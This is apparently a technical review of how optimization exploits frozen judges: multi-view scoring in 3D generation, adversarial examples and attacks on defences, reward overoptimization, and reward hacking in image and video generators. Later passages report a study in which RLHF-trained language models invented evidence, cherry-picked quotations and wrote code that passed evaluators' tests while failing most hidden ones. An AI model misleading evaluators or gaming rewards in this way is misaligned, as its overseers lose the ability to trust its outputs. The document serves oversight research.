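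*CoherenDream* (Jiang, Zeng and Yeung, 2026) also finds that fine-tuning on 3D datasets makes objects match the prompt less well, especially when the prompt describes several things interacting. Some objects go missing and others end up in implausible positions. To correct this, *CoherenDream* adds a language model that takes a grid of four views, lists the objects and the relations between them, and steers the 3D object toward the prompt. On 45 prompts, the system scored 81.4 on TIFA, a test made up of questions about what the pictures show, compared with 77.4 for MVDream.

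That comparison shows that MVDream could be improved, but it doesn't show that joint judges do worse than single-view ones, because the table of scores includes no ordinary single-view system. In Fei and colleagues' count, reviewers rated MVDream's objects as matching their prompts about as well as ProlificDreamer's and better than DreamFusion's, though CLIP recognized ProlificDreamer's more often. Joint judging may still worsen the match for complicated prompts without affecting an average over simpler ones, and extra faces may also have lowered the single-view systems' ratings.

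### Adding a coherence term

Jiang, Zeng and colleagues, in *JointDreamer*, try to keep the broad knowledge of a single-view judge and add only the comparison between views. They define

p(x₁, …, x_N) ∝ exp(C(x₁, …, x_N)) · p(x₁) · … · p(x_N),

where C is a *coherence* score that is higher when the pictures fit together. Ordinary score distillation is the special case C = 0. A suitable C supplies the deduction for extra faces that was missing from the toy example with the dog.

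They tried three models for C on 16 prompts selected because they tend to produce extra faces. The first is a small classifier that takes two pictures and their relative camera positions and predicts whether the contents are consistent. The second, Wonder3D, predicts how an object in one picture would look from another angle, and the coherence score depends on how close its predictions are to the actual renders. The third compares the renders with MVDream's version of all the views.

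| Coherence model | Objects with several faces | Time per object |
|---|---|---|
| None (score distillation) | 100% | 50 minutes |
| Pair classifier | 12.5% | 80 minutes |
| Wonder3D | 31.2% | 119 minutes |
| MVDream | 6.2% | 54 minutes |

With 16 prompts, these rates correspond to 16, 2, 5 and 1 failures. The classifier's result is the most informative about joint scoring, because the classifier can't generate images and only judges pairs. Training it took two days on one chip. When the researchers replaced its corrections with random numbers, the objects came out shapeless, so merely disturbing the optimization doesn't explain the improvement.

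They also tried adding MVDream's score to the single-view score, as Fei and colleagues did. With a high weight on MVDream, the objects left out parts of the prompt, and with a low weight, extra faces returned. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a simple sum is hard to balance. But Fei and colleagues' refined system had 6% failures and a good match on 78% of prompts, which suggests that a sum can work tolerably well. The two methods are also more similar than they seem. With MVDream as the coherence model, C is the negative squared difference between the object's pictures and MVDream's version of them, and Shi and colleagues write MVDream's score distillation loss in nearly the same form.

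Test results conflict on whether JointDreamer follows prompts better than MVDream. In the original tests on 153 prompts, CLIP matched 88.5% of JointDreamer's pictures to the right caption, compared with 33.6% of MVDream's. *CoherenDream*, a later paper with three of the same authors, reports a lower TIFA score for JointDreamer (73.7) than for MVDream (77.4). The two papers used different prompts and measures. The original tests may also have put MVDream at a disadvantage by stopping every system after 5,000 steps at 64 pixels, since MVDream normally runs for 10,000 steps and switches to larger pictures halfway.

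### A generator that already knows about 3D

Another option is to keep scoring views separately and rely on the policy to produce sensible objects. *Native 3D generators* learn from 3D data and output a whole object directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Nabla-R2D3*, train such generators further with rewards that judge flat pictures. The reward for an object z is

log R₃D(z) = average over cameras c of log R(v_c(z)).

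This reward scores each view separately, and Liu and colleagues point out that DreamFusion's objective has basically the same form. The reward doesn't penalize a second face, so the protection has to come from the generator, which rarely produces one before this training.

The method's target is therefore the original generator's distribution multiplied by R^β. This is the optimum under a reference penalty in different notation, and here a larger β gives the reward more influence. Liu and colleagues compared the method with three older ways of training on the same reward, a model's rating of how attractive the pictures are.

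| Training | Reward | Distance from reference pictures (lower is better) | Match to prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.72 | 55 | 34.6 |
| DDPO | 4.54 | 173 | 32.6 |
| ReFL | 5.82 | 353 | 21.9 |
| DRaFT | 5.51 | 338 | 22.9 |
| Nabla-R2D3 | 6.44 | 218 | 25.9 |

Nabla-R2D3 got the highest reward and drifted less than ReFL and DRaFT, but it still drifted a long way, and its objects matched their prompts less well than before training. With a reward model for human preferences, however, DRaFT got a higher reward than Nabla-R2D3 (32.7 versus 27.9), though it again drifted further. DRaFT optimizes the reward directly, without aiming for a distribution tied to the original generator. A generator's knowledge of 3D protects against extra faces only as long as training preserves it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, DRaFT brought back a severe multi-face problem, while Nabla-R2D3 produced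 a normal object from the same random seed.

Liu and colleagues describe two failures of their method. One comes from a reward for accurate surfaces. A separate model estimates from a single colour picture which way each part of the surface faces, and the reward is higher when the object's actual surface agrees. The estimator sometimes infers shapes that aren't there, for instance on a juice carton with grapes on it, and training then builds the wrong geometry into the object. This failure comes from misreading a view, and using a native 3D generator doesn't prevent it.

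The other failure appears when training goes on too long. The reward keeps rising, but the generator's shapes gradually become less natural, and animals end up with strange feet. The trade-off was already measurable earlier in training. Between 200 and 600 steps, the attractiveness reward rose from 5.29 to 6.24, while the distance from reference pictures grew from 114 to 205 and the match to the prompt fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

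One of their other rewards avoids the estimator's mistakes by rendering the object's surface directions and depth from the same camera and checking whether they agree. Both come from the object itself, so no model has to estimate its shape from colours. But this only tests whether the geometry is coherent, and a well-formed second face would pass.

### Rewarding consistency directly

Generators such as MVDream output pictures, and a set of pictures may not correspond to any possible object. Xie, Li and colleagues, in *Carve3D*, turn this into a reward for a similar four-picture generator, Instant3D:

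1. The generator draws four views of an object.
2. A reconstruction model builds a neural radiance field from them.
3. The program renders that 3D object from the same four cameras.
4. It compares each render with the original picture, using a measure of how different two images look. The smaller the difference, the higher the reward.

If the pictures contradict each other, no single object can reproduce them all, so the renders come out blurred or broken. To check the measure, Xie and colleagues took consistent views of a real 3D model and repainted increasingly large parts of one view. The measured difference rose steadily with the size of the repainted area.

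Under the original reward, a generator could score higher by making the object smaller, because most of each picture is white background, which is easy to reproduce. Xie and colleagues blocked this by cropping both pictures to a square around the object and enlarging them to a fixed size before comparing them. More views would not have helped, because the judge already had all four and the fault was in how it turned them into a score.

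Training on 30 prompts lowered the average difference on more than 400 test prompts from 0.089 to 0.061. Ten times as much ordinary training on 3D data lowered it only to 0.069 and made the pictures less varied and realistic. In a survey of 15 people, 68% of responses rated the new model's objects as more consistent, but responses were evenly split on which model followed the prompts better.

The reward doesn't depend on the prompt, and long training made the pictures follow the prompt less closely. In one training run, a pug in a bee costume lost its body at a point where the KL divergence from the original model was high. The pug matched the prompt better earlier and later in the run, when the divergence was lower. Xie and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty and stopped training once the divergence reached a set limit.

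The reward also can't be expected to remove extra faces, because a dog with two faces is a possible 3D object and four accurate pictures of it are consistent with each other. MVDream differs because it learned both which objects are likely and which pictures could show the same object. Narnhofer, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-3D by Stitching a Multi-View Reconstruction Network to a Video Generator*, use a similar consistency reward but add scores for how good each picture looks and how well it matches the prompt. This partly addresses the problem, but the added scores still evaluate one picture at a time.

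### Four cameras on a simulated robot

In robotics, extra cameras can reveal a limb hidden behind another, or a gap between a robot's hand and an object it appears to hold. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether extra cameras improve training. Its simulated robots receive an ordinary task reward, for example for running at a set speed, plus a bonus based on video. A frozen model rates how well short clips match a description of the task. The program films each recorded run with one camera, chosen at random from four spaced 90 degrees apart.

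The ratings depend partly on the camera. Front views often score higher because they show more, much as image models favour faces. Luo and colleagues therefore use the ratings indirectly, training a second model to predict which of two runs the video model would rate higher, based on the robot's joint angles and other internal measurements. Comparisons across cameras and an extra training term help cancel the effect of the viewing angle. The bonus shrinks as the robot's behaviour comes to resemble the ten best-rated sequences so far.

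The frozen model never receives two views of the same run together, so the experiment tests the effect of better coverage, not of joint scoring. The table shows average returns out of a possible 1,000. Each entry in the main results uses three training runs.

| Task | 0° camera | 90° camera | 180° camera | 270° camera | Random choice of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 914 | 929 | 912 | 931 | 919 |
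| Run | 611 | 651 | 875 | 568 | 749 |
| Slide | 560 | 639 | 647 | 658 | 735 |
| Sit (hard version) | 528 | 659 | 452 | 724 | 757 |

Luo and colleagues report that using four views instead of one raised returns by 98 points for running, 96 for sliding and 98 for sitting. These gains match the difference between four cameras and the 90-degree camera alone. Compared with the best single camera for each task, four cameras scored 77 points higher for sliding and 33 higher for sitting, but 126 lower for running. Results varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations above 100 points for sliding and sitting.

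Random choice compares more favourably with an average camera. The four single-camera results average 676 for running, 626 for sliding and 591 for sitting, well below the results with random choice. Using several cameras therefore seems most useful when nobody knows in advance which one shows the important part. It made no difference for standing, which can be judged from any angle.

The video bonus can also catch faults that the task reward misses. In the sitting task, the task reward was high whenever the robot was close to the chair, even if it was leaning on the chair or sitting on its leg. With the video bonus added, the reward for those positions was low. On a stair-climbing task, however, robots trained with the bonus averaged 209 points, while robots trained with the same algorithm on the task reward alone averaged 283.

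### What a joint judge can still miss

Joint scoring corrects contradictions between views if the judge receives the conflicting views together and can recognize the conflict. MVDream's sets of four contain only pictures spaced 90 degrees apart, so the judge never sees two pictures taken 45 degrees apart together. Nearby pictures have less need to be judged together, because they show much of the same surface and the object itself keeps them consistent.

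Judging several views together still misses any part of the object that none of the views show. MVDream's cameras stay between 0 and 30 degrees above the horizontal, so its judge gets no views from below or directly overhead. DreamFusion's single-view judge did get overhead pictures. Liu and colleagues note that their rewards, like other methods that judge flat pictures, do not supervise an object's internal structure. A 3D-printed part could look right from all sides but have a cavity where it needs to be solid.

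A judge can also misread the views even when it has all the ones it needs. Jiang and colleagues gave the language model in *CoherenDream* special training, which raised its accuracy in their tests from 21% to 76% at describing the relations between objects and from 34% to 89% at identifying the objects. Another language model did the grading. The number of views stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from a better judge.

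## Adversarial examples: when the judge misreads what it sees

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has optimized until a model misreads it, even though the input contains everything needed for the right answer. This differs from a cavity inside a 3D-printed part, which the judge misses because no picture shows it. We can tell the two failures apart by giving the same view to a better judge. If a person looks at exactly the pixels the model received and correctly identifies a turtle, the model misread them.

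### Climbing a frozen classifier

An image classifier takes the n numbers that make up a picture x, each between 0 and 1, and gives a probability P(y | x) for every label y. Training adjusts the classifier's settings to fit a set of pictures. An attacker freezes the classifier and adjusts the picture instead. To get the false label y*, the attacker looks for a picture x′ that maximizes

log P(y* | x′), with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

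A common limit is ε = 8/255, about 3% of the range from dark to bright. The standard method, *projected gradient descent*, repeats three steps:

1. Calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each number would affect the score.
2. Move each number a small step in the direction that helps.
3. Pull back any number that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the range from 0 to 1.

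Score distillation climbs a frozen image model in much the same way, but adjusts a 3D object instead of pixels.

The attack works well partly because pictures contain many numbers. A small change δ alters the score by about g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where gᵢ is the gradient for number i. If the attacker moves every number by ε in the direction that helps, all the terms are positive and add up to ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). With random noise of the same strength, most of the terms cancel. If all the gradients are the same size, the attacker's pattern moves the score about √n times as far as typical noise. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 numbers, so √n is about 388. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise but fail against an attack of the same strength.

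Most of these directions mean nothing to a person, who relies on shapes and larger areas of colour. Natural pictures contain little fine speckle of this kind, so training probably does little to control how the classifier responds to it. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) similarly suggests that people and classifiers use slightly different rules that agree on most pictures, and that an attacker searches for the exceptions.

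A judge can also misread a view by failing to react to something that matters. CLIP, for example, reduces the 150,528 numbers in its input to an *embedding* of 512. To a first approximation, the input can therefore change in at least 150,016 independent directions without changing the embedding. These directions span a null space like the one for row and column sums, except that here the judge receives the information and then discards it.

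### Fooling a classifier from almost every angle

A pattern that depends on exact pixel values is fragile, and early adversarial examples often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed. That suggested a cheap defence, which was to look from a random angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed how an attacker can overcome it. Their method, *expectation over transformation*, maximizes

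average over t of [log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))],

where t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting, d measures how different two pictures look, and λ sets the price of a visible change. The program draws new transformations at each step and follows the average gradient, so it keeps only changes that work across the whole range.

For 3D objects, x is the coloured pattern on the surface, and t produces a picture of the object from a random position. The attack changes the pattern but not the shape. For any one position, each pixel is a weighted sum of the surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to calculate. Athalye and colleagues attacked a standard classifier, chose the false labels at random, and tested the results on new random views.

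| Object | Right label before the attack | Right label after | Chosen false label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 70.0% | 0.9% | 96.4% |
| 200 simulated 3D objects | 68.8% | 1.1% | 83.4% |
| 3D-printed turtle, labelled "rifle" | 100% | 2% | 82% |
| 3D-printed baseball, labelled "espresso" | 100% | 10% | 59% |

The simulated objects came from ten 3D models with 20 false labels each. For the printed objects, the program also simulated camera noise and errors in the printer's colours. The researchers then photographed each printed object 100 times from various viewpoints.

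Taking more photographs of the turtle wouldn't help. If the classifier labels 82% of random photographs "rifle", a majority vote over five independent ones gives "rifle" about 96% of the time. Voting corrects errors that differ from view to view, but this turtle's surface produces the same error in most views.

An optimizer can also adapt to random views if it trains on them. A system that learns from a fresh random view at every step is already performing expectation over transformation, even if no one intends an attack. Random views still make exploitation harder. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object, which a person is more likely to notice.

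A person and a model can also disagree because they receive different pictures. Many systems shrink an image before passing it to a model. If the program keeps only every tenth pixel in each direction, the model receives 1% of the pixels. Someone who controls those pixels can make the small copy show a different picture from the full-size image. The model may read its copy perfectly, in which case the disagreement comes from the shrinking, and a person can discover this by looking at the small copy.

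### Natural pictures from the same kind of search

Climbing a frozen judge doesn't always produce meaningless speckle. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, start with a caption and search for a picture whose CLIP embedding points in the same direction as the caption's. If the program adjusts pixels directly, the picture gets a nearly perfect score but looks like noise. Fort and Whitaker instead write the picture as

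I = ½ + ½ tanh(P₁ + … + P₂₂₄),

where each P is an image at a different resolution, from a single pixel to 224 × 224, enlarged to full size before the program adds them up. The tanh function keeps the result within the valid range. The program adjusts all the layers at once for 100 steps. At each step it averages the gradient over three frozen CLIP models and 32 altered copies of the picture, with random shifts of up to 56 pixels and added noise.

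The results include recognizable volcanoes, street scenes and flags. As in natural photographs, the strength of detail at frequency f falls roughly as 1/f². In an example with parts of the method removed, adjusting pixels directly gives an adversarial pattern. Adding the shifts, noise and extra CLIP models gives some structure but no coherent picture, and the natural-looking image appears only with the layers. Random views and several judges weren't enough by themselves, which is consistent with the turtle example.

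Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory of why the layers help. Part of the reason is probably that the gradient for each pixel in a coarse layer sums the gradients of all the image pixels it covers. In a speckled pattern these mostly cancel, whereas in a broad patch of colour they add up, so the search builds large shapes quickly. The layers therefore change which high-scoring picture the search reaches first. Adversarial pictures still score well, and the search can still reach them because the 224 × 224 layer can produce any picture by itself.

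The method shows that a frozen judge can guide a search to good results if the search favours natural pictures. A reference penalty relies on the same condition. The method doesn't show that CLIP is robust, because an attacker can still adjust the pixels directly. The layers also don't remove every exploit. CLIP tends to give high scores to pictures that contain the requested words as text, so Fort and Whitaker add a negative weight on the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to keep text out. The evidence is mainly example pictures, and their quality varies between prompts and runs.

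Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, describe Direct Ascent Synthesis as essentially an adversarial attack. They used it to make pictures that match the internal representation of a word in Gemma 3, a model that handles text and images, and then checked the pictures with GPT-5. GPT-5 had played no part in the search, so it was unlikely to recognize a picture that exploited a quirk of Gemma. When the pictures were made to match Gemma's first layer, GPT-5 recognized about half of the animals and 30% of the celebrations if it was told the category. Without that hint, it reliably recognized only animals. Some of the failures may reflect what Gemma represents at that layer rather than a flaw in the method.

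### Testing a defence built on the same idea

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had earlier built a more robust judge by giving an image classifier four copies of each picture at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. The classifier also makes predictions at many of its internal layers, on the theory that if an attack makes the last layer detect a car instead of a dog, earlier layers will still detect the dog. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that one very confident layer can't decide the result.

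Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny pictures with 10 and 100 labels, using AutoAttack, a standard set of automatic attacks. With changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value, the classifier was still right about 72% and 48% of the time, respectively, without any training on adversarial examples. Attacks on it also tended to produce changes that a person could interpret, which they took as a sign of robustness.

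The first attempt to refute the claim reported accuracy near zero, but it contained a mistake. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's picture instead of the original, so the total change could reach 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the error and, with others, published a corrected test, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024). Its results for 100 pictures from each collection are averages over ten runs.

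| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, optimized against a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax and the randomness had made the score so jagged that gradients no longer pointed toward the nearest adversarial example. Zhang and colleagues still found such examples by replacing CrossMax with a plain average during the search and then applying expectation over transformation. Passing AutoAttack had shown only that one fixed set of attacks failed. The interpretable changes were not a reliable sign of robustness either, since the classifier produced them and still failed on most pictures.

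Fort measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version of the classifier, so the figure depends on the version. He also showed a lecture audience two successfully attacked pictures and a short list of labels. Most people agreed with the classifier that a house was now a road and a sea was now a mountain. In such cases the attack may have changed what the picture shows, and if so, the classifier's label shouldn't be counted as a misreading. Two pictures are too few to tell how common this is, and Zhang and colleagues found some changes that were interpretable and others that didn't seem to be.

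### Reward models have the same weakness

Reward models are neural networks too, so they can have errors that a search will find. No attacker is needed, because training the policy is itself a search. This search is narrower than one that adjusts every pixel, because the policy can exploit only errors that its outputs can trigger.

The 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model stood in for people, gave this failure its usual name, *overoptimization*, and a formula. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score follows

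d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and
d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and larger reward models have a smaller β. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

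Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose that its score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Then for outputs with a score of s, the average gold score is

s · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real. The gold score then rises more slowly than expected, but it doesn't fall. It falls only if the reward model's errors get systematically worse as outputs become less familiar. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model favours length even where extra length no longer helps.

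The same pattern appears in methods that fit the policy directly to human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes these methods well, with GPT-4's preferences as the standard. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

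Training a reward model on more comparisons raises the ceiling on improvement, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the best gold score attainable with each, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. By their theory, this 500-fold increase in data raises the ceiling by only about 40%. A curve based on √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, fitted the results almost perfectly (R² = 0.992), but one based on log M fitted nearly as well (0.990). A curve based on M fitted poorly (0.571). The experiment therefore supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

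### Combining several reward models

If each judge makes different mistakes, optimizing against several at once should make them harder to exploit. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the image generator Janus-Pro. One of the reward models predicts which images people prefer, another detects whether the requested objects are present, and a third is a language model that judges how well the image matches the prompt.

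Training on any one of these rewards mainly improved closely related measures and often lowered others. The preference reward produced oversaturated colours, while the other two produced simple scenes centred on the objects. Combining the preference reward with the object detector gave steadier, more balanced gains, but the colours remained too strong. Under every reward, the generator drew bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and people merged with animals.

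To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one with such faults and one without. The preference model gave the faultless image the better score in 108 pairs, about what chance would produce. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and the language model did so in 149. A bent racket is still recognizable as a racket. Adding up these scores can't penalize a fault that none of them reliably reflects, just as taking more photographs can't correct an error that the turtle causes from most angles.

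Hong and colleagues describe the generator as exploiting this gap, but it may be more accurate to say that training left the visible faults uncorrected. Their measure of these faults showed no meaningful improvement during training with the existing rewards, as one would expect if the faults did not affect the scores.

Whether the images got worse overall depends on the generator. GPT-4o rated their realism in a separate benchmark.

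| Training reward | Realism, 1-billion-parameter generator | Realism, 7-billion-parameter generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Human preference | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Both, plus a penalty for visible faults | 0.58 | 0.65 |

For the smaller generator, even the flawed rewards improved realism. The larger generator started out more realistic and lost realism with either reward alone, but not with both. The last row adds a new judge, a language model that looks for unrealistic details, using instructions that Hong and colleagues tuned automatically on about 200 labelled images. It preferred the faultless image in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding this judge lowered beauty ratings from 0.60 to 0.52 for the smaller generator and from 0.68 to 0.59 for the larger. The new judge is also frozen and was wrong about 39 of the pairs, so with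 longer training the generator could learn to exploit its errors too.

### A frozen judge for video

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, studied a video generator that works with *latents*, a compressed numerical form of the video that a decoder later turns into pictures. Their reward model scores the latents directly, while they still contain noise, because decoding every video during training would take too much computation. It receives the whole clip, unlike rewards that score single frames. The noise may hide some fine detail, but motion should mostly remain detectable, so the failure looks more like a misreading of the input than a result of missing input.

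With no other constraint, the reward climbed to about 0.95 within 20 updates. The videos were blurred by step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. Su and colleagues then added an anchor by also training the generator on real videos in the ordinary way, and the decline was slower. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while measured motion fell from 68.06 to 27.78 out of 100, figures that match a drop from 49 to 20 moving videos in a test set of 72. Image quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23. By the end, the reward model scored generated videos higher than real ones, at 0.781 against 0.540.

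Su and colleagues attribute this to the generator producing videos outside the range the reward model was trained on. In another run with a frozen judge, the reward model's internal features separated real from generated videos almost perfectly, and the generated ones clustered in a region where every score was high. It is less certain how quality fails, because two sets of figures for step 500 disagree. One shows motion falling to 54.17 with image quality nearly unchanged, while the other shows image quality falling to 60.01 with motion nearly unchanged.

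### What updating the judge changes

The obvious remedy is to retrain the judge on the policy's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

β · d · log k.

This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances can be added together. Each doubling of the number of rounds then brings the same gain, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated experiments, where overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round and the gains got smaller. Starting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that started elsewhere often failed to recover from early overoptimization, so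 switching to a better judge may not undo the effects of training against a worse one.

In the video experiments, updating the judge alone only delayed the collapse. Su and colleagues retrained the judge on the generator's new videos and set a fixed high score as the generator's target. Motion first increased and then nearly disappeared. Their full method, CoRe, avoided this for as long as they ran it.

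| Generator | Motion | Image quality | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| Frozen judge, step 1,000 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |
| Updated judge with a fixed target, step 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 95.59 |
| Same run, step 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 97.50 |
| CoRe, step 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 92.89 |

The last column shows how a fault can improve a score, since a subject that never moves looks the same in every frame.

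CoRe updates the judge ten times for each update of the generator. The judge learns to prefer good real videos both to generated ones and to poor real ones, such as videos with no movement. Without the poor real videos, it could learn only to detect whether a video is real. The generator no longer aims for a fixed score. It gets no further reward once its video scores as high as a good real video for the same prompt, and a separate term keeps its internal features close to that real video's. The new information comes from real videos that people had already compared, and nobody has to label the generated ones.

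CoRe raised the average of six quality measures from 81.38 to 84.05, but only because motion increased. The other five measures fell on average, and image quality ended about as low as it did with the frozen judge.

The target seems to matter as well as the updating. Su and colleagues trained three versions from the same starting point for 100 steps, all with an updated judge. With a fixed target, motion fell to 56.94. With a relative target, the score of a matching real video, motion stayed at 69.44, and keeping the features close to the real video's raised it by another 12 to 15 points. The fixed target was 0.9, but the judge gave both real and generated videos about 0.55, so the generator was always under pressure to score higher than real videos do. With the relative target, that pressure was absent in 44% of the steps. None of the runs they list combines the relative target with a frozen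 judge, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would remain without updating the judge.

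## Judges who read excerpts and summaries

People who judge long texts rarely read them in full. What they miss depends partly on who picks the part they read, which may be the judges themselves when they run short of time, a system rewarded for a high score, or a rival rewarded when that system loses. Most experiments here use QuALITY, a collection of long stories and articles with multiple-choice questions. The researchers usually keep only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

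### Three minutes per answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. They trained one language model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

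The 35 people who judged answers could see the passage but had only three minutes. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a person reading at a typical speed would get through less than a fifth of that in the time allowed. The 10 people who judged programs had ten minutes, saw the whole program and could run it on inputs of their choice.

Wen and colleagues used cheaper substitutes for such people to provide the reward in training. For the questions, they tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of QuALITY arguments, made without a time limit, and the other from the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For the programs, they gave the reward for passing the two easiest of a problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. This resembled what evaluators did in a pilot study,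 where they wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | All judgments in error, before | All judgments in error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialized reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

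Acceptance of wrong outputs rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points, while the models barely improved at the tasks. With the specialized reward model, the evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing. The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per row according to the sampling plan.

The evaluators put no less effort into judging the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, and when reviewing programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less, so the flawed reward probably matters more than training itself.

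The trained model invented more convincing evidence, picked quotations more cleverly and contradicted itself less. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

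### A reward model without the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and found that the reward models for QuALITY never received the story. Their input contained only the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument. That isn't enough to determine which answer is right, so the reward models could only favour arguments that sounded right.

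The policy also lacked most of the story, because the training software kept only the first 482 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the originals, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. Even with a perfect judge, then, the policy could not have learned to answer most of the questions. When they reran the training, the policy learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time. The software also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

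Wen's team told the critics that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check long articles either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention this. A table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage. The critics consider the missing passage a bug that any developer would fix, and doubt that the results reflect ordinary RLHF.

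They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving the full story to both policy and judge. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, although an appendix gives 36% to 70%. When they removed the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, which shows that access to the story greatly affected what the policy could learn.

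But it doesn't explain the original result. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, accuracy fell somewhat as the reward rose. With the newer model, accuracy no longer fell, even though the stories were still cut. They call it reward hacking only when accuracy falls as the reward rises, so a model that becomes more convincing while its accuracy stays flat wouldn't qualify, though it would still fit Wen and colleagues' description. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether evaluators would still come to accept more wrong answers in the repaired setup.

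The data also don't show how much of the 24-point rise comes from unread text and how much from misread arguments. During training, the failure came mainly from missing material. The human evaluators' errors are harder to classify, because the evaluators could have looked up anything. People without a time limit get 89% of QuALITY's hardest questions right, which suggests that lack of time caused many of the errors. An invented quotation fools only someone who doesn't search for it, whereas a fallacy is visible in the argument itself. With programs, overlooking a bug in the code is a misreading, but missing one that shows up only on untested inputs is closer to not seeing part of the output. Having a second group judge the same outputs without a time limit would help to separate the two causes.

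### An adviser who picks the quotations

In another group of experiments, called *consultancy*, the judge can't open the story and depends on an adviser who has read it. The adviser argues for one answer, shows excerpts and replies to the judge's questions. A coin flip decides whether the adviser has to defend the right answer or the wrong one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed this setup as a worst case of RLHF in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

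The adviser can omit passages but can't forge them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses software to compare every quotation with the story and mark exact matches as verified. Khan and colleagues note that without such a check, an adviser could make up a different story.

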